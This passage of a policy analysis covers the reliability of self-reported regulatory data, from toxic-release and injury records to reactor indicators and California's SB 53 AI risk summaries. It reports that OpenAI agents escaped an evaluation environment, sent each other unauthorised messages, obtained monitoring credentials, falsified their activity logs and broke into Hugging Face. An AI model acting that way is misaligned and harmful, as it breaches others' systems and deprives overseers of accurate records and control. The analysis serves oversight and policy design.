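De Marchi and Hamilton used the monitor readings to decide which chemicals they could fairly test. If higher first digits were steadily rarer in the readings for a chemical, they expected the same pattern in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

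The test can't show how large an error is or whether it favours the company. If every plant reported half its true emissions, the figures would still follow Benford's law, just as they would if the plants switched from pounds to kilograms. Honest figures can also fail the test if they cover a narrow range. For example, if a car model always gets between 20 and 39 brake complaints a quarter, no quarterly count will begin with 1.

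*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) applied Benford's law to the total releases of 7,684 sites. On average, the share of figures beginning with each digit was within about a third of a percentage point of the prediction. The study concluded that the data contained no widespread errors or manipulation. This conclusion is too strong, because the test would miss a uniform understatement, and pooling all the chemicals could hide a problem with one or two. The earlier finding on lead may be out of date, though. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, also used Benford's law and found signs that plants' lead figures had become more accurate.

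### Reductions created by a reporting threshold

Even accurate reports can make an improvement look larger than it is. A site has to report its releases of a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, which in Massachusetts is usually 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a site that uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000 cuts its use to 9,900. Its reported release falls to zero, although it may be releasing almost as much as before.

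Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have happened this way. The state also collects figures on chemical use and asks sites why they have stopped reporting a chemical, which made it a good place to study. An earlier version of the research, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), covers 1,092 sites from 1990 to 1999. Sites stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times and gave a reason about a third of the time. In two-thirds of those cases, the reason was that the site still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold.

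Bennear predicted the reasons for the remaining cases, mainly from how far above the threshold each site had been and how much it had released. To set an upper limit on the threshold's effect, she assumed that every site that dropped below it kept releasing the chemical at its last reported level. Reported releases fell by 54% between 1991 and 1999, but the fall was 31% when these assumed releases were included. The threshold could therefore account for up to about 40% of the apparent improvement.

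When Bennear counted only the sites that gave the reason themselves, the maximum was about 15%. The true figure may be lower, because a site that uses less of a chemical will probably release less of it. However, in 287 cases a site fell below the threshold and later resumed reporting, and its releases were on average 796 pounds higher than in its last report before it stopped. These sites may not be typical, because they stayed close to the threshold.

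The threshold also distorted rankings. When Bennear divided sites into four groups by their releases, adding the missing amounts moved up to 45% of sites to a different group. Up to 66% of the sites in the apparently cleanest group moved, compared with 24% in the dirtiest. Regulators will therefore make fewer mistakes if they use the data to find heavy polluters than if they use them to reward clean sites.

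These results may not apply to the whole country, because sites elsewhere released, on average, about seven times as much as those in Massachusetts. In 2001 the EPA lowered the national reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of sites reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, but total reported releases rose by less than a fifth. About half of that increase came from sites that had not reported lead the year before, so the old threshold had excluded most of the sites but only a small part of the lead.

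### Workplace injuries that nobody counted

US employers keep logs of injuries at work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey collects figures from these logs at about 165,000 workplaces. Workers' compensation claims provide a separate record. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, used names, ages, injury dates and employers' details to match the survey's individual cases with compensation cases in six states from 1998 to 2001. They included only injuries that kept people off work for more than three days, or more than seven in New Mexico.

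Both lists were incomplete, but the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many injuries were on neither. This method is called capture-recapture, because biologists developed it to count wild animals. Suppose the survey lists 60 injuries, the compensation system lists 80, and 48 are on both lists. The survey has found 48 of the 80 compensation cases, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all injuries, there must be 100 in total. The general formula is

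N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both. Together the lists contain 92 different injuries, so about eight are missing from both.

The formula assumes that an injury on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is probably wrong, because the same person at a company may handle both kinds of paperwork, and an injury that a worker never mentions will rarely reach either list. Boden and Ozonoff therefore repeated their calculations with different odds ratios, which measure how strongly the lists depend on each other. If the odds of being in the survey are five times as high for injuries in the compensation system as for other injuries, the number missing from both lists in the example rises from eight to 40 and the total from 100 to 132, so the survey includes only 45% of injuries.

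The table gives Boden and Ozonoff's estimates of the share of injuries that each source recorded.

| State | Compensation, if lists are independent | Survey, if lists are independent | Compensation, odds ratio of 5 | Survey, odds ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 84% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 85% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 61% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
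| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 45% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 52% | 53% |

Even assuming that the survey and the compensation records were independent, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. Differences in reporting also make comparisons between states unreliable. If workers in West Virginia and New Mexico got hurt equally often, the survey would show a rate about 50% higher in West Virginia because employers there reported a larger share of injuries.

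Other estimates of the undercount are also large, but they vary. A similar study in Michigan found that the government survey recorded only 32% of injuries, while a national health survey of households suggested that it recorded about 70%. Boden and Ozonoff think the Michigan result may differ from theirs partly because the two studies treated companies with several sites differently, since the government survey covers only some of a company's workplaces. All these data are more than 20 years old, so employers may now report a larger or smaller share of injuries.

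### Reactor indicators and the 72-hour rule

The NRC can check some of reactor operators' quarterly totals against other records. For example, inspectors compare the number of safety system failures in a plant's indicator with the number the plant reported as individual events. Both figures come from the operator, but a mismatch would show that at least one was wrong.

The definition of an indicator can also affect how operators behave. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines an unplanned power change as a change of more than 20% of full power that begins less than 72 hours after staff discover an abnormal condition. Unplanned shutdowns have a separate indicator. The NRC calculates the rate over four quarters:

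Rate = (unplanned power changes × 7,000) / hours of operation

The 7,000 hours are about a year of normal running. If the rate is above six, the plant leaves green, the best band, and may face more oversight.

Suppose a reactor has run for 7,000 hours with six unplanned power changes, and on Monday morning its staff find a worn pump. Reducing power on Wednesday to repair it would count as a seventh change and move the plant out of the green band, but reducing power on Friday wouldn't count. Waiting is often sensible because it gives staff time to plan the repair, but the rule also gives an operator near the limit a reason to wait even when the pump needs attention sooner. There appears to be no public evidence that operators have delayed power changes for this reason.

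The NRC did investigate a similar concern, raised by some industry representatives, that counting manual shutdowns could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The agency tested a replacement indicator for six months and found that it would probably miss some shutdowns that the existing one counted. Fixing this would have complicated reporting, so the NRC kept the original indicator, and the possible incentive to hesitate remains.

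In another case, the NRC decided that an apparent loophole was useful. One indicator measures the percentage of decisions that staff get right in emergency drills, and a plant needs at least 90% to stay green. A plant with 14 failures in 120 decisions scores 88%, but it can raise this to 91% by holding extra drills and getting the next 40 decisions right. The NRC considered limiting how many drills could count, but concluded that it wanted plants to practice more. It added a second indicator, which measures the share of emergency staff who take part in drills, so that a plant couldn't succeed by coaching one small team.

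### Totals that rarely leave the best band

The NRC set most of the green limits so that about 95% of plants would have met them in the past. In practice, plants exceed them much less often. NRC staff found 1.18% of indicator results outside the green band in 2000 and 0.47% in 2004. Eight indicators had been green at every plant since the first full year. The staff concluded that the programme had done less than they expected to identify poorly performing plants early, although it had helped operators improve in some areas.

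Plants may have become safer, the limits may have been too generous, or operators may have learned how to stay within them. As with England's hospital targets, the results alone don't show which explanation is right. Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets assumes that part of performance can represent the whole and that gaming doesn't matter. Their companion article in the *BMJ*, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, calls good measures, such as waiting times, "dials" and imperfect ones, such as death rates, "tin openers", which can give false alarms and false reassurance. There are no usable data on much of the quality of health care.

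The reactor indicators also give false reassurance. When the NRC tested its indicator for radioactive releases on past data, only four of the 11 plants the agency considered poor performers left the green band, and none of the six good performers did. Leaving the green band was therefore a useful sign of trouble, but most poor performers stayed in it.

A broader test on 17 reactors found that the indicators could generally separate the best from the worst but were less effective for those in the middle. One of the reactors the NRC had rated as average was Davis-Besse, where it later missed severe corrosion. Both tests compared the indicators with the NRC's opinions of the plants, which may have been wrong or relied on some of the same events as the indicators.

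### Error, ambiguity and deliberate distortion

A gap between a total and an outside record doesn't show whether the company made a mistake, misunderstood the rule or tried to mislead. The direction of the error can help distinguish between these. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland that appeared in Toxics Release Inventory data but did not exist. A company trying to look clean would not report pollution it hadn't caused, so this was probably a mistake.

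Ambiguity in reporting rules is easier to identify when a change in one rule affects reports under another. Boden and Ozonoff cite research showing that when states make it harder to claim compensation, the number of lost-time injuries in the federal survey falls by 10%, even though the survey's own rules stay the same. Some employers apparently believe, wrongly, that they don't need to log an injury if the worker can't claim compensation for it.

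The nuclear industry has a formal process for resolving this kind of confusion. Operators can send in questions about the definitions, and the answers become part of guidance that the NRC produces with the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). But the process has often been slow. An indicator for shutdowns in which a reactor lost its normal cooling raised so many questions that the NRC replaced it in 2007 with one for shutdowns with complications. In a white paper, NEI (2026) now proposes dropping the replacement too.

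Deliberate distortion is the hardest to prove. Employers may leave injuries out of their logs because they fear a high rate will bring an inspection, but Boden and Ozonoff say they don't know the main reasons for under-reporting. The digit patterns for lead and nitric acid could come from careless guesses as easily as from dishonest ones. Bennear found that sites close to the reporting threshold were the most likely to drop below it, as expected if they were avoiding reports. But ordinary changes in production would produce the same pattern, because a site just above the threshold needs only a small fall to go below it.

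### Individual reports also go missing

Compensation claims are individual reports but, like Honda's death and injury claims, they were far from complete. Even Boden and Ozonoff's more favourable estimates suggest that about a third were missing in Minnesota and New Mexico. They also cite a 1998 study which estimated that Dutch employers had reported only 35.6% of workplace injuries to the government. In Connecticut, only 21% of people with an arm, hand or shoulder condition that a medical professional had linked to their work said they had filed a claim.

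The compensation systems were nevertheless more complete than the survey in five of the six states, probably because injured workers lose money if nobody files a claim but not if the employer leaves the injury out of its log. Completeness may depend more on whether someone outside the company benefits from a report than on whether the report is individual or part of a total.

Individual records make it possible to measure the under-reporting. If researchers had only the totals of 60 and 80 from the earlier example, they could not tell how many injuries were on both lists. The lists might contain as few as 80 different injuries or as many as 140, and researchers could not estimate how many both had missed. A regulator that collects only totals would have to obtain the case files from a sample of companies before it could make this estimate.

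## Periodic summaries of frontier AI risk

Boden and Ozonoff could estimate how many injuries were missing because both of their lists contained individual cases. The same check is not possible with the periodic filings that California collects from AI developers, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarise their conclusions about the risks of using their own models internally, but not to list or count cases. Developers have had this duty only since January 2026 and the filings are confidential, so the best guides to what they are likely to contain are the statute and a serious incident in July 2026.

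### Two channels to the state

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text on AGORA, all of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. Only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send periodic summaries.

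An event report can be very short, with less detail than California requires about a test car that brakes hard. Under the codified section, available on the legal database Counsel Stack, the report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

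The periodic summary has no required contents beyond its subject. It need not give the number of incidents, the hours of use, the models involved, the method of assessment or the views of staff who disagreed. The developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses internal risks, and must follow it, so it cannot ignore the subject altogether. But the developer writes the framework, and so chooses how to carry out the assessment. Because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", the developer might not have to produce a summary for a quarter in which it made none.

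Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under this kind of rule, a company that has to report only when it assesses a risk has a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous if the law sets no minimum standard for them. Carmakers made much the same point about NHTSA's proposed list of safety evaluations.

SB 53 also lets a developer choose another "reasonable" schedule instead of filing quarterly, but it does not define "reasonable" or set a deadline for filing after a period ends.

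Few people will read the summaries. The statute lets the attorney general and Cal OES pass event reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it includes no such provision for the summaries. The legislature justified secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Arnold and Llerena find limits on sharing among officials hard to understand, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security. The legislature's concern is a stronger reason to keep the summaries from the public than from other officials who handle secrets.

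### What a false or empty summary would cost

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, a fine of this size does little to encourage honesty. Suppose an honest summary would lead a developer to delay a model at a cost of $20 million. A developer that hides the problem faces the same delay and a $1 million fine if the state finds out. Honesty is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. With a $10 million fine, the figure would be 67%. A developer may also care about its reputation, but a confidential filing puts less of that at stake.

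The chance of discovery is probably well below either figure. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Whistleblower reports are the closest thing to an independent record. SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. Employees in other roles may not qualify for the new protection, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

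### How the bill changed before it passed

Earlier versions of SB 53 had stronger checks. A California Senate press release on one version said companies would have to disclose their risk evaluations in redacted form. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. The table shows the changes that most affect reporting.

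| Feature | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Three of the four categories require actual harm |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
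| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith |

Publication and auditing can partly replace each other, because outside researchers can criticise published assessments and an auditor can compare secret ones with the company's records. The amendments removed both. They also narrowed the set of incidents that companies must report. This made the periodic summaries more important, because the state now usually has no other way to learn of a dangerous event that hurt nobody.

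### New York, Illinois and a count for chatbots

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so an event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside all three. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours, whereas California has two deadlines that depend on severity. A short deadline helps only with events that the definition covers.

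California has also adopted a true periodic count for a different AI product. SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. As enacted, the law requires operators to report the number of these referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, along with a description of their protocols. The office must publish the data.

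The law limits each report to those items, so operators will not supply exposure figures. If an operator reports 1,000 referrals one year and 3,000 the next, it might have three times as many users, or the same users might be in greater distress. The rise might also be a good sign, because the operator's software might have become better at recognising distress.

This makes the count harder to use than a count of brake complaints, where a lower number is better if it is reported honestly. An operator that feared criticism for a high total could make its software less sensitive, and fewer people in danger would get help. An operator that wanted to look careful could raise its total by sending the hotline number to anyone who mentioned feeling sad. To interpret the total, the state would need the number of users and conversations, and the results of a standard test of how many at-risk messages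 the software detects.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role on 21 July.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured. The conduct resembled two kinds the law lists under catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

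The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers. To qualify, a model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all of them. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest to show.

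Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before some of the evidence appeared. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published an investigation which found that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to establish. The same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The state's answer was a defensible reading of the statute, but a developer that had filed a report would also have had a defensible reading.

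Nobody can tell whether the conditions apply without first investigating. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports should produce this information, so a law should not require companies to establish it before they report. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would have covered the Hugging Face case on the day OpenAI linked its models to the incident. Mission Local reports that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside SB 53.

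### The warning signs on a quarterly calendar

OpenAI's models had shown related behaviour for two months. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately | No known response |
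| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed messages and internet access in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4 July | Agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team opened an incident the next day, and evaluations later resumed |
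| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and made the connection the next day |

The reporting rule determines how soon the state could have learned of the late May observation or the June alert. The dates in the next table assume that the rule covered both events, that the team made its observation on 26 May and that the company filed on the last permitted day.

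| Reporting rule | May observation reaches the state | June alert reaches the state |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ending 31 May, filed the same day | 31 May | 31 August |
| Quarter ending 30 June, filed the same day | 30 June | 30 June |
| Quarter ending 30 June, filed 30 days later | 30 July | 30 July |
| Calendar year, filed on the last day | 31 December | 31 December |
| Event report within 15 days | 10 June | 12 July |
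| Event report within 72 hours | 29 May | 30 June |

A quarterly summary could have arrived nearly six weeks before the intrusion or nearly three weeks after it began, depending only on the schedule. A duty to report each event within 15 days would have brought the May observation to the state a month before the intrusion, but the June alert a day too late. Even with the faster rules, Cal OES would have had to understand a brief technical note and persuade the company to act within days or weeks.

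A bigger obstacle was communication inside the company. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, although a team had seen both the messages and the internet access in May. Whoever writes a periodic summary may not know what a team has seen either. Requiring the company to collect these events every month could help, because somebody would have to ask each team for them.

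A summary could have warned Cal OES only if it had included facts that SB 53 does not require: that agents had reached the internet despite a restriction, that separate agents were exchanging messages, how many times this had happened, and whether staff had found the cause or let the work continue. None of these facts is an assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer could honestly write that it had assessed that risk and judged it low without mentioning any of them.

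The law may not cover this kind of activity, because it does not define "internal use". OpenAI was training and evaluating the main model involved, and a small number of its staff used it for research. A developer could argue that a model still being tested is not yet in use.

OpenAI also lacked some of the most useful figures in June. Its later analysis found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run, and that serious unauthorised communication between them also increased. A quarterly count of either could have shown a clear trend, but OpenAI measured these rates after the intrusion, using monitoring it had improved based on the investigation. A duty to report the counts would have worked only if OpenAI had also been required to monitor for these behaviours.

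OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, although hindsight makes them look clearer, as it did in the GM ignition switch case.

Outside investigators have not settled whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer window, from 26 June to 13 July, but neither includes May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it investigated the problem. The public account of what the company knew in May therefore rests mainly on its own report.

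### What an outside reader learned from withheld material

Some developers publish much longer risk reports than SB 53 requires, and much can depend on the parts redacted from the public versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR read unredacted versions of its reports. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on one model generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

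Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covered three threats: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report also described particular failures, including a case, listed in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them. A narrative report can therefore describe a near miss if the company decides to include it.

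METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

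A one-line summary of "low risk" would have matched METR's conclusion but left out why the risk was low, which is what a regulator most needed to know. The risk may stay low as models improve if safeguards are the reason, but if the reason is that models are not yet capable enough, each new model weakens the case that risk is low. METR also changed its view of the monitoring after reading examples, which a total or a short summary would leave out.

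This is one reader's judgement of one company, and the public cannot check it without seeing the examples. The company also chose to give this outside reader access. Under SB 53, Cal OES receives only the summary unless the developer volunteers more.

A reader with full access can at least say whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies had no other redacted information important to its conclusions. California could require a similar statement with each periodic summary, with little added burden. Even a careful periodic assessment can go out of date before the next one. METR's covered 16 February to 16 March, ending eight weeks before an OpenAI agent left the first message for others.

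### Counts that a summary could include

Legislators could make the summaries more informative by requiring specific figures in them. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggest questions for Congress to ask AI companies, some of which amount to requests for yearly counts. One is how often an internally deployed model acted outside its authorised limits, for example by leaving a test environment or evading monitoring. Another is how many of those events the company disclosed to a government, an affected third party or the public.

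The table develops these questions into possible counts, with the exposure data that each would need and the easiest way to game it.

| Count | Exposure or context | Easiest way to improve the figure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a model exceeded its authorised access | Hours of agent activity, by level of safeguards | Add hours of routine work | Separate rates for each level of safeguards |
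| Monitoring alerts, and cases where staff let the activity continue | Share of agent activity monitored | Make the monitor less sensitive | Plant known cases and report the share detected |
| Days from the start of an event to its detection | Number of events detected | Leave out events with an unknown start date | Count those events separately |
| Events disclosed to affected organisations or governments | All confirmed events | Leave doubtful events unconfirmed | Audit a random sample of closed cases |
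| Internal risk assessments started, finished and abandoned | Number of models in internal use | Never open an assessment | Require one for each model |

The exposure problem could be severe. CyberScoop reports OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the settings of the public ChatGPT product. Suppose a company's models compromise infrastructure in 1% of evaluations with reduced safeguards and 0.01% of evaluations with public settings. Running 10,000 evaluations with reduced safeguards would produce 100 cases. Adding 90,000 with public settings would produce nine more cases but lower the overall rate from 1% to 0.11%. Reporting a separate rate for each setting would show that the models' behavior had not changed.

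Incident counts depend on the tasks in a test as well as on the safeguards. In the evaluation that led to the intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in unauthorised messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved. A company could reduce its incident count by removing impossible tasks from its tests. That would make testing safer but also hide how the model behaves when it gets stuck on a real job.

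A rule would also have to define what counts as one event. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Covino and colleagues cite tens of thousands of automated actions. A company could accurately report the attack as one event, about 700 or tens of thousands. Events that spread from agent to agent also violate the Poisson model's assumption of independence, so the usual alarm lines would give false signals. Reporting both the number of incidents and the number of agents in the largest one would avoid some of the confusion.

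Better monitoring will raise the number of cases an honest company reports. If there are 100 real cases and the company's monitor improves from detecting 30% of them to detecting 90%, its count rises from 30 to 90, though its models behave exactly as before. Planting known examples in the logs would help to correct for this. A company that planted 200 examples and found 60 could estimate its detection rate at 30%, so 30 real detections would imply about 100 real cases. Sampling error in the planted examples alone would give a range of roughly 80 to 130. Real cases may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if a model is trying to hide them.

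Companies can lower some counts by changing permissions. If a developer gives every agent access to the internet, unauthorised internet access falls to zero. This would be lawful, and a log would contain no violations, so the summary would also need to list any restrictions the company had relaxed.

Automatic logs of unauthorised connections could make the definitions more precise, as numerical braking thresholds do for cars. But OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs, and Axios reports that they also gained access to credentials for a security monitoring tool. A reporting rule for AI therefore has to guard against distortion by the models as well as by the company, for instance by keeping a copy of the logs on a system the models cannot access.

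Regulators would also struggle to build a statistical baseline. A baseline usually requires at least 20 past figures, which would take five years of quarterly filings to collect, and developers replace their models much faster than that. Regulators do not need a baseline for successful escapes from a restricted environment, however, because the expected number is zero and even a single case deserves attention.

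That weakens the argument for counting successful escapes instead of reporting them individually. If a company has five in a quarter, writing five short records takes little more work than reporting the total. But nobody will want 50,000 reports when its models make 50,000 unsuccessful attempts. It would be sensible to record each success individually and report failed attempts as monthly totals, with a random sample of the underlying logs.

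### Proposals for changing the law

Arnold and Llerena make the strongest case in this field for periodic reporting. They want states to collect more information about unreleased models, and think regular reports would be less burdensome than a report for every event. They also cite METR's argument that a fixed schedule avoids the incentive to rush an assessment before releasing a model. They would keep rapid reports for a small group of severe incidents, but think many incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion could wait for a periodic report. If writing a rapid report would interfere with the response to an incident, they would allow a brief notice followed by a fuller account.

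A monthly report would suit warning signs such as dozens of minor cases in which agents exceed their permissions. It would suit an intrusion into another organisation's systems less well, because the victim needs to know who is responsible. Hugging Face waited five days after its own disclosure for the public explanation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach of SB 53. Scott Singer and colleagues argue that governments risk entrenching bad policy if they regulate early and leaving people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and generates evidence for later laws. They accept that California needs to ensure companies send it enough information about serious incidents.

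Singer and colleagues also write that the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims, while ARI argues that SB 53 lacks verification. The statute supports ARI on the periodic summaries, since it does not give Cal OES the power to inspect a developer or demand the assessment behind a summary. The attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but in response to a public disclosure rather than as a routine check.

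*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a fair objection to writing a fixed list of counts into a statute. A list from 2025 might have omitted messages between agents that were supposed to work alone. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to revise what companies report. Frequent revisions would make the counts harder to compare over time, but models change so quickly that the old counts would soon lose much of their value anyway.

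In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had opposed the year before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

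This would close the gap around models that are not yet in use, and a duty to monitor would address the lack of measurements before July. But the definition is narrower than it looks. It would clearly cover the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it might not cover the unauthorised messages in May, which stayed within OpenAI's own systems. The company would judge whether reaching the internet without permission "could" lead to a breach of somebody else's security, so most of the early signs might still go unreported.

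Another objection is that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could protect established developers from newer ones. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, makes this argument in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though he accepts that the safeguards may also be necessary. The periodic summaries apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which limits this effect unless the state lowers the threshold.

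California's own plan goes furthest. In November the state released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the announcement of the report, lists its main recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

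Independent testers would address the main weakness of the summaries because they could check what a company tells the state against the company's records. California has already passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. But a tester's value depends on access. METR and Redwood had the expertise to examine OpenAI's early warning signs, but the terms of their investigation prevented it. A law requiring independent testing would need to let the tester choose the dates and the questions.

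Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027.

### What the public has seen so far

As of early December 2026, neither the state nor any developer appears to have published a periodic summary filed under SB 53. The Cal OES page has a link for submitting reports but no count of those received. The law makes the summaries confidential, so the lack of published ones doesn't show that developers have failed to file. But in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that oversees the law, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

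The state's first annual totals are not due until January 2027. They will cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so they need not include anything from the periodic summaries. The total for the year of the Hugging Face intrusion will be zero if developers report no qualifying incidents.

The attorney general must publish a separate yearly report for the legislature and the governor on warnings from protected employees, also anonymised and aggregated. This report could provide a limited check on the companies. If it showed ten employee warnings while Cal OES reported no incidents, legislators would have a reason to ask questions, but they could not identify the companies involved from the totals.
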